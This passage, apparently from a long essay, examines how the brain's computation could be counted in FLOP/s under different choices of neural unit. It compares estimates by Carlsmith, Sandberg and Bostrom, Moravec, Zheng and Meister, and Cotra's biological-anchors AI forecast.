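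Shiu and colleagues then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would activate MN9, and tested the predictions by activating the same cell types with light in real flies. Ten of the 11 types predicted to activate MN9 made the flies lift the segment, as did 4 of the other 95. The predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but predicting that no type would work would have been correct for 87 per cent. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false positive.

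Some of the model's errors may result from what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom activates MN9 in real flies, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, which leaves nothing to inhibit. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model omits. When the researchers reduced the expression of a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, the effect was the same as silencing the cells.

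Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate. In their main test, they predicted only whether MN9 would fire at all, which is much easier than predicting when or how strongly it would fire. They also did not compare the point neurons with simpler units, so a model that used firing rates instead of spikes might have done equally well.

Lappalainen and colleagues built a successful model of the fly's visual system without spikes. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, and many of the real cells signal with graded voltages. The wiring diagram supplied the connections, but the properties of the cells and synapses were unknown. The researchers assumed that all cells of a type were alike, which reduced these properties to 734 adjustable numbers. They then trained the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

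They trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly to brightening and others to darkening. The median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the best single model was correct for 30. The models also identified the two best-known families of motion-detecting neurons.

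Both the wiring and the training mattered. Networks with the correct wiring but random cell properties still predicted cells' preferences for brightening or darkening well, but predicted their preferred directions of motion poorly. Trained networks that included only which cell types connect to each other also did poorly. The researchers therefore had to know what the circuit was for, which neuroscientists do not know for most of the brain. Versions with different cell properties also performed similarly, so success at the task did not reveal the properties of the real cells.

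Almost all the model neurons had a single compartment, but CT1 needed more because it is a huge cell that spans the fly's entire optic lobe, and its parts are electrically almost separate. The researchers gave it one compartment for each column in each of two regions, or 1,442 compartments in a model with 721 columns. Even in a model built on simple neurons, the right unit was the whole cell for most neurons but a small part of the cell for CT1.

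Other researchers are using the same kind of wiring data to propose functions. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicted from structure alone that six cell types in the fly's visual system help it see shapes. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) looked for groups of neurons that act together and found that small, largely independent groups best describe the brain's dynamics, although earlier analyses had found short paths between almost any two neurons. Experiments that stimulate the cells will have to establish how far activity spreads.

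These successes are good evidence that synapse counts and simple neurons can explain some computations, but weaker evidence about human cortex, where pyramidal cells have much larger dendrites whose branches can produce NMDA spikes. A direct test would also need a human wiring diagram, which does not exist. It would have to cover about two million times as many connections as the fly map, based on the figures in Scientific American's *The brain, solved*.

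## Counting the brain's operations per second under each choice of unit

Anyone who counts the human brain's operations per second has to choose a unit before the evidence has established which one is right. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) reports that published estimates of the brain's electrical data processing range from about 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 3.2 × 10²⁹ bits per second, a factor of about two billion billion.

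### How often neurons fire

Nearly every total depends on an average firing rate. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, but according to Carlsmith, recordings from living animals usually give rates between 0.01 and 10. Even these recordings may overstate the average, because electrodes detect active cells more easily than quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of neurons in the cat visual cortex may be "silent" cells that rarely fire.

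Energy use provides a separate check, because each spike uses energy. In 2003 Peter Lennie used this to estimate that neurons in the human cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose values that all tend to understate the energy each spike uses, the estimate rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

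Older estimates of the brain's computing power, most of which predate Lennie's calculation, assumed much higher firing rates, often 10 or 100 spikes per second. Such rates are closer to those of a highly active neuron than to the average. In 1998, for example, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷. With one spike per second, the same method gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

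High rates still appear in newer work. Martins and colleagues estimate that 242 trillion synapses receive 4.3 × 10¹⁵ spikes per second, or about 18 per synapse. If the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex each receive one spike per second, as Lennie's higher figure suggests, the rest would have to average more than 50 spikes per second.

Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which seems reasonable for the cortex. The range is less well supported for the whole brain, because about 80 per cent of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which Lennie's calculation does not cover. Multiplying an average rate by the number of synapses also assumes that neurons with many output synapses fire about as often as neurons with few.

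### A total for each unit

The table applies these rates to 86 billion neurons. Each firing rate or population is assumed to take one new value every 10 to 100 milliseconds, with 100 neurons in each population. Each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons is assumed to have 30 dendritic branches. Each branch spikes 5 to 10 times as often as the cell body, as Jason Moore and others found in 2017 when they recorded from dendrites in living rats.

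| What someone counts | Calculation | Total per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm | one rhythm for the whole brain | 40 cycles |
| Population states | 860 million groups × 10 to 100 | 9 × 10⁹ to 9 × 10¹⁰ values |
| Spikes | 86 billion neurons × 0.1 to 1 | 9 × 10⁹ to 9 × 10¹⁰ spikes |
| Dendritic spikes | 480 billion branches × 0.5 to 10 | 2 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹² spikes |
| Firing rates | 86 billion neurons × 10 to 100 | 9 × 10¹¹ to 9 × 10¹² values |
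| Transmitter releases | 30 per cent of arrivals | 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹⁴ releases |
| Arrivals at synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals |
| Integrate-and-fire neurons | 86 billion × 5 FLOPs × 1,000 ms | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich neurons | 86 billion × 13 FLOPs × 1,000 ms | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 86 billion × 1,200 FLOPs × 1,000 ms | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
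| Networks that imitate neurons | 86 billion × 20 million FLOPs × 1,000 ms | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |

Only the last four rows are in FLOP/s. The others count events or values, and converting them requires assuming how many FLOPs each one represents. If each counts as one FLOP, arrivals at synapses come to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and spikes to less than 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Both figures describe the same activity, since one spike arrives at thousands of synapses.

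### What a model neuron costs

The last four rows come from simulation. An integrate-and-fire neuron is a point neuron whose summed input leaks away over time. The Izhikevich model adds a second equation, which lets it fire in bursts or fire more slowly during a long stimulus. The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates how the membrane's channels open and close to produce each spike. Keil (2015), in *From Neuronal Models to Neuronal Dynamics and Image Processing*, reports that the three models require about 5, 13 and 1,200 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, respectively. Carlsmith cites similar figures, without verifying them, from a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, who designed the second model.

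These totals leave out synapses, which outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 or more, yet they are at least as large as the totals for synaptic arrivals. This is because a simulation usually recalculates every neuron at least 1,000 times per second, whether or not anything has happened, while a synapse is counted only when a spike arrives.

Operations can also be counted per spike for neurons and per millisecond for synapses. Sarpeshkar's estimate used 1,200 FLOPs for each spike a neuron fires, not for each millisecond. At one spike per second, that reduces the Hodgkin–Huxley total from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A program that updates every synapse once a millisecond makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes arriving at synapses.

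The length of the time step can affect the total more than the choice of neuron model. Some simulations of integrate-and-fire networks need steps of 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how the neurons synchronise. At 5 FLOPs per step, simulating 86 billion of these simple neurons would take 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the Hodgkin–Huxley total.

The largest figure in the table comes from the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to copy a simulated cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that it performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. The first layer, which connects the recent input at 1,278 synapses to 128 units, performs about 5.7 million of each. Each of the other six layers performs about 0.6 million multiplications and as many additions. A three-layer network with the same dimensions would therefore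 need three-quarters as many operations, so the later success in copying neurons with three-layer networks doesn't lower the total by much.

Applying this estimate to every neuron is also questionable, because most neurons are not large pyramidal cells. Restricting it to the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The bigger doubt is whether reproducing the brain's function requires copying neurons so precisely. Carlsmith treats the figure as a sign of possible hidden complexity but not as strong evidence.

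### Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith uses the term "mechanistic method" for estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to model the brain's signals so well that the model could perform the same tasks.

The estimate multiplies 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals at synapses per second by 1 to 100 FLOPs per arrival, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper value of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs per spike and leaves some room for processes that a simple model omits.

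The next estimate is of the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. The low end is again 10¹³ FLOP per second, for one FLOP per neuron every 10 milliseconds, and the high end is the Hodgkin–Huxley total of 10¹⁷. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to regard the high end as more than necessary.

Learning adds another 1 to 100 FLOPs per arrival. A simple rule that strengthens a synapse according to the activity of both cells takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update, and the standard way of training artificial networks roughly doubles the FLOPs needed to run them. Lennie's energy figures also suggest a modest addition, since more than half of the energy used in the neocortex goes to ordinary signalling. But Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Konrad Kording, one of the experts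 interviewed, suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, which would require more FLOPs because there are far more channels than synapses.

Finally, Carlsmith adds almost nothing for neuromodulators, glia, gap junctions and electric fields, because each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than ordinary signalling. Gap junctions fit this argument least well, because a simulation may have to update them at every step, not just when a spike arrives. With millisecond steps and one spike per second at ordinary synapses, gap junctions would need more updates in total than those synapses unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer.

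The count also depends on whether a neuron is treated as a single point or as a set of dendritic subunits. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per nonlinear step, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOPs per update. Dividing the inputs among ten dendritic subunits raises this only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more subunits than inputs, which caps the increase at a factor of about 11.

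But that argument depends on the model processing all 1,000 inputs at every step. If each input spikes once per second, only one is active in an average millisecond. A model that processes inputs only when they arrive would use about 11 FLOPs per millisecond without subunits, and about 1,100 more with 100 subunits that it updates every millisecond. Dendrites could therefore multiply the computation required by the least demanding models by about 100, even though they add little to the most demanding ones.

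Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, says the range could be too low if the brain depends on very precise timing, complicated dendrites or forms of learning that take a lot of computation. It could be too high if neurons are so noisy and redundant that modelling groups of neurons would be enough, or if evolution left the brain less efficient than it could be. Carlsmith finds the reasons it could be too high more convincing. In the full report, Carlsmith also warns that the experts interviewed were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures.

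Drawing on other methods as well, Carlsmith judges overall that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10 per cent. These are personal probabilities about what would be sufficient, not measurements of what the brain does.

Another method avoids choosing a neural unit by scaling up from a part of the brain that engineers can partly imitate, such as the retina. Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and scaling up from artificial networks that predict its output more fully gives 10¹⁶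 to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Together these estimates span eight powers of ten, so their overlap with the mechanistic range only weakly supports it.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's table

The widest set of totals comes from a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's causal workings at some level of detail. For each level of detail, they multiplied the number of things to simulate by the FLOPs each one needs per time step and by the number of time steps per second.

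*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates the computation needed to simulate the brain at different levels of detail. The least detailed model with an estimate treats the brain as 100 million populations of neurons with 10¹³ connections. At one FLOP per connection per step and 100 steps per second, this model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A network of spiking neurons needs 10¹⁸, and a model that divides neurons into electrical compartments needs 10²². Adding the chemicals of the cell's metabolism brings the total to 10²⁵, and adding proteins brings it to 10²⁶. The highest estimate is 10⁴³, for simulating 10²⁵ individual molecules at 1,000 FLOPs per molecule per step and 10¹⁵ steps per second. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, participants thought the necessary level lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, a range of seven powers of ten.

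The figures are rough, and at least two look inconsistent. As Carlsmith noticed, the assumptions for spiking neurons (10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOPs and 1,000 steps per second) multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. In an appendix of estimates, Sandberg and Bostrom give 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments each. They seem to have counted 1,200 FLOPs per compartment per second instead of per millisecond. Correcting this would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²¹.

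Research since then has done little to narrow the range. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that it is still unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. Simulations have changed in scale, and the main obstacle to running them has changed too. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* describes a model of the mouse cortex with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Other groups have used large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but with much simpler neurons.

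Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory and the speed of moving data between processors, not the number of operations. The roadmap's figures of 8 bytes per connection and 10¹⁵ connections imply 8,000 terabytes of storage. Izhikevich once ran a large brain simulation without enough memory for its synaptic weights, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. The number of operations can therefore depend on the machine as well as the model.

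### A limit from physics

The brain's energy use also sets a limit of a different kind. According to a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

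20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

In 2016 Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second, using 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. The formula gives that smaller energy if one uses the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which may explain the difference.

The limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible operation, whose input can be recovered from its output, can in principle use less energy. The limit also bounds the brain's own operations, not the number of calculations needed to simulate them. A program that tracks every molecule performs many calculations for events that erase nothing, so Sandberg and Bostrom's totals for detailed chemistry can far exceed 7 × 10²¹ without breaking any physical law. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain's performance would take more FLOP/s than this kind of limit suggests,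 but does not consider the argument conclusive.

The brain probably processes far fewer bits per second than the thermodynamic limit allows. Simon Laughlin and others estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy per bit. If that ratio applied to all 20 watts the brain uses, the brain would process roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimated that the cortex spends only about 0.1 watts on computation and 3.5 watts on communication. They define computation as combining inputs in the receiving cell, and communication as sending spikes along axons and releasing transmitter. At 0.1 watts, Landauer's formula gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ erasures per second. But this division already assumes a choice of unit. Someone who thinks the brain computes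 with spikes or transmitter releases would count much of the 3.5 watts as computation too.

### Which choice matters most

The assumptions differ greatly in how far they move the total. Changing one at a time has roughly these effects:

- **Number of neurons**, from 61 to 99 billion: a factor of less than 2.
- **Number of synapses**, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵: a factor of 10.
- **Average firing rate**, from 0.1 to 1 spike per second: a factor of 10, or 1,000 if the upper figure is the older 100.
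- **FLOPs per arrival at a synapse**, from 1 to 100: a factor of 100.
- **Neuron model**, from integrate-and-fire to Hodgkin–Huxley: a factor of 240.
- **When synapses update**, from each arriving spike to every millisecond: a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.
- **Copying individual neurons**, from integrate-and-fire to the seven-layer network: a factor of 4 million.
- **Level of detail**, from Sandberg and Bostrom's populations to single molecules: a factor of 10²⁸.

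The first three are facts about the brain that better measurements could settle. Knowing all three exactly would narrow the range of estimates for the total by a factor of less than 200, as long as average firing rates are between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second. The remaining choices concern how much detail a model needs, and counting more cells or spikes won't decide them.

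## Whether a brain has an equivalent amount of machine compute

The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion to develop, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. People often ask which machine is equivalent to a brain, a question Carlsmith thinks needs clarifying. He compares it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. The number depends on whether the brick bridge must carry the same traffic, copy the steel one's structure, or be something that local builders know how to make.

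### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Carlsmith divides the possible meanings into four groups. The broadest is the smallest number of FLOP/s a machine would need to perform every cognitive task a brain can, by any method. Such a minimum may exist, but we can't find it by studying the brain. Someone who works out that 100,000 bricks would do the job of the steel bridge knows that the minimum number of bricks is no higher than that, but not how much lower it is. Paul Christiano, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with nearly the greatest possible efficiency while using most of its resources. If so, the brain would be a better guide to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

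A narrower meaning requires the machine to perform the tasks in a brain-like way, but it leaves open how brain-like the machine has to be. A program could divide work between two halves as the brain's hemispheres do, yet use different methods from the brain within each half. Asking for "the brain's algorithm" doesn't settle this, because a physical system can have several levels of algorithm at once. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s it would take to play *Donkey Kong* "the way the MOS 6502 does it". The answer depends on whether the program has to copy the chip's transistors, its logic gates or only its larger parts. One simulation of every transistor ran at a thousandth of the chip's speed on a computer whose clock was about a thousand times faster, so it needed roughly a million times as many clock ticks as the chip.

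Equivalence can also refer to a system that people could find, for instance by training an artificial network. This meaning is the most useful for predicting when such systems will exist, but the answer then depends on data and research methods as well as on brains. Training compute also becomes relevant, and it can be far greater than the compute needed to run the finished system. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs per image, but training it took about 10¹⁹.

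Finally, people may want a rating for the brain like the one on a chip's specification sheet. Any method of rating the brain should give the right answer when applied to a chip. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the true figure. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's rating in the same way.

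Under Carlsmith's most promising definition, a machine's compute rating is the number of FLOP/s needed to match whatever an ideally skilled programmer could make it do. This gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a V100. Applying the definition to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. If only teaching counts, the brain's own ways of learning limit what the programmer can do, but if unlimited rewiring counts, the programmer could turn the brain into a different device.

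The comparison also depends on which of a chip's resources is compared. Christiano roughly estimates that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. A V100 moves more over both short and long distances, so if the brain's computing power is in proportion to its communication, one V100 should be enough to match it. But a V100 has only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes of memory. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

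### The argument against conversion

The case against expressing a brain in FLOP/s has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Converting a brain's activity into FLOP/s requires a unit of brain activity to count, and a known number of FLOPs for each one.
2. Neuroscience has not established such a unit.
3. Therefore, nobody has established a conversion.

The second premise is well supported, since no candidate has passed every test and different circuits may use different units. If the brain had several correct units, as a chip does, we still could not convert between them without the brain's design, which nobody has. Agreeing on a unit would not be enough to fix an equivalent amount of machine compute either, because two people could agree to count spikes arriving at synapses and still disagree about whether each one counts as one FLOP or a hundred.

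The first premise is true if "equivalent" means a brain-like model or a rating like a chip's, but false if the machine only has to perform the same tasks. A computer that did everything a brain can do would show that its FLOP/s were enough, even if nobody understood how neurons did the same things. Carlsmith's example is multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which takes a person a great many spikes and a computer one FLOP. People can check that the computer's answer is correct without knowing what each spike contributed.

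The conclusion doesn't imply that a machine can't match a brain, or that matching one would take an enormous amount of computation.

### What an upper bound can establish

The strongest reply to the argument is that an upper bound doesn't require a unique unit. Carlsmith is looking for a number of FLOP/s that is big enough, not one that is uniquely equivalent to the brain. If the brain computes with firing rates, a model that reproduced every spike would still work, because the spikes determine the rates, though it would use more compute than necessary. Someone could therefore leave the choice of unit open, model the brain in enough detail to cover all the candidates, and treat the compute it requires as a ceiling.

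This works only if the model leaves out nothing that matters. A model that reproduces a brain's spikes also reproduces its firing rates and the spiking activity of its populations, but to get the spikes right it may need to include NMDA spikes in the dendrites, or neuropeptides. The reply therefore requires a description known to be sufficient, rather than a unique unit. That requirement is easier to meet, but nobody has met it for a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Adding detail makes the upper bound more likely to hold but less informative, and simulating every molecule would set it at about 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

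A working simulation of a simple animal would help. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulation of *C. elegans* behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to build one, told him that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system.

Without such a test, the upper bound depends on judgement. Some experts start with simple models and want evidence before adding detail, while others start with the full biology and want evidence before leaving any out. Carlsmith also notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than that it is necessary. His range is a reasonable guess at what would be enough, but it can't support a claim that a computer is equivalent to half a brain, because half of an upper bound may still be more than the brain needs.

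### Scaling up from the retina

Comparing brains and computers by function, as Moravec did with the retina, seems to avoid the choice of unit. The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres, and Moravec treated each fibre as reporting whether there was an edge or movement in one patch of the scene. In his experience with robot vision, detecting either took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections per second because people can't distinguish separate images much faster than that:

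10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina by Moravec's figures. He rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Moravec assumed that detecting edges and movement is a fair summary of what the retina does. But the retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to an enormous range of light levels. He also assumed that the rest of the brain is like the retina, but the retina is more specialised, has fewer connections between its cells and probably changes less with experience.

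Scaling from the retina to the whole brain also requires choosing a unit, and the choice of mass is disputed. Anders Sandberg preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Scaling by synapses gives a factor of 100,000 to a million. The choice between neurons and mass makes a large difference for the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons but only about 10 per cent of its mass.

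Later models of the retina do a harder task, predicting the spikes of its output cells. Carlsmith discusses a three-layer network that Niru Maheswaranathan and others trained in 2019 on recordings from salamanders watching natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. The network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs to predict one second of one cell's activity. Predicting 2,500 cells together would take only 12 per cent more, because the cells share most of the computation, so each cell would need about 10⁷ FLOP/s. A million cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s. A 2017 network by Eleanor Batty and others, trained on primate cells, would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a million cells if each cell needs its own copy.

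These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. The newer models may use far more computation than the task requires, and they cover only a narrow range of images. But much of the gap arises because Moravec and the later researchers described different functions. Determining what the retina does for the brain requires deciding whether its exact spikes matter.

The same difficulty is worse in the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an artificial network that classifies images about as accurately as people do on one standard test, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images per second. Scaling this up requires knowing what share of the visual cortex does the same job, which Carlsmith compares to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He tries values from 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex to 10 per cent of the whole visual cortex, and multiplies the network's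 compute by 10 to 1,000 to allow for its remaining weaknesses. The results range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he calls the inputs "very made-up".

### What a language model's compute shows

It is much easier to calculate the FLOP/s of an artificial system. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, meaning each adjustable number that it uses for that token. Ignoring the extra work of relating the token to earlier text,

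FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

An open-weight model with 40 billion active parameters that generates 50 tokens per second would perform about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's range for the brain.

This shows that 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s is enough for whatever the model can do at that speed. It doesn't show that the brain performs a similar number of operations, or that this amount would be enough for everything else a brain does, such as controlling a body. The figure also depends on how fast the model runs and how many people it writes for at once. At 10 tokens per second it would write the same text using 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while writing for 100 people at the original speed would take 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

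A given level of performance also does not correspond to a fixed amount of computation. In 2019 researchers could train a network to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with about 44 times fewer FLOPs than AlexNet needed.

The cost of running models has fallen quickly too, though the rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 10-fold and 1,000-fold per year, depending on the score. Another estimate is 24.5-fold per year for one set of mathematics problems and about 3-fold for a different set. Prices are an imperfect measure of computation, since they also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. But *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics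 card are a year or less behind the most capable models. Much of the improvement therefore comes from doing more with modest hardware. If the FLOP/s needed for the same score keeps falling, "human-level performance" doesn't correspond to a single quantity of FLOP/s.

### Ten bits per second

A very different comparison looks at how much information a person's behaviour contains. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate this at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

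2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings in the next second, which is equivalent to about 10 bits per second. Other skills give similar figures. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded had inspected it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits, or nearly 12 per second. The estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects.

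The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone cell in the eye can transmit 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. They put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at about 100 million. The ratio would be smaller if they had used the input carried by the optic nerve, which they estimate is at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million.

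They also say that a single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person. This assumes about two bits per spike and a few spikes per second. At Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second, the rate would be about 0.3 bits per second.

Critics have mainly questioned what the 10 bits leave out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only differences that change the outcome of a task, so how hard a key is hit would count for a pianist but not for a typist. *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), from Case Western Reserve University, reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious tasks such as walking could have much higher rates. Sauerbrei and a colleague, Pruszynski, have since argued that unconscious control of movement engages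 most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Even Anthony Zador, who praised the work to Scientific American, described it as a speed limit on conscious thoughts.

Zheng and Meister consider unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of 180. By their calculation, the kittens learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the brain unconsciously stores vast amounts of visual detail, but it doesn't address the control of movement.

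Even if the estimate of 10 bits per second is right, we can infer little from it about the brain's FLOP/s. A program that tests whether a huge number is prime may perform billions of operations to produce one bit, "yes" or "no". Zheng and Meister themselves treat the gap between the brain's billions of neurons and the slowness of human behaviour as unexplained, not as evidence that the neurons do little.

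By their figures, even the amount of machine memory equivalent to a brain depends on what one counts. At 5 bits for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain could store about 50 terabytes. But a person who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds less than one, for a total of about one ten-thousandth of the synaptic capacity.

### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

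In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of brain computation to forecast when AI would match human abilities. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then when developers would be able to afford it. The training estimates were based on several "biological anchors". Some used the computation in a human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the system had to learn, from seconds to years. Another used the computation in all the animal brains that had ever existed. The combined forecast centred on the 2050s.

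Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, concludes that this forecast now looks about twenty years too late. The main error was in the expected growth of effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently developers use it, rather than in the anchors. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold per year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than expected. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030. Growth may be even faster now, as Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the computation used to train leading language models had risen 5-fold per year since 2020, not counting better algorithms.

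The choice of brain unit matters little here because even an error large enough to ruin a measurement of the brain would shift the forecast by only a few years, as long as training compute keeps growing. If the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the estimate for the brain, raising that estimate from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s makes the training requirement 10,000 times larger. Developers would cover that difference in about seven years if training compute grew 3.6-fold per year, and in about four if it grew 10.7-fold.

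For the same reason, the forecast is poor evidence that Cotra estimated the brain's computation correctly. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result, and acknowledges that the method may have succeeded by luck. The corrected date of 2030 also matches current opinion rather than an event that has already happened. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* points to a follow-up arguing that biological anchors are useful for "bounding, not pinpointing" dates. Bounding dates does not require an agreed unit, but it still assumes that the brain estimate is high enough and that training can find a system of that size.

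### Counting digital minds

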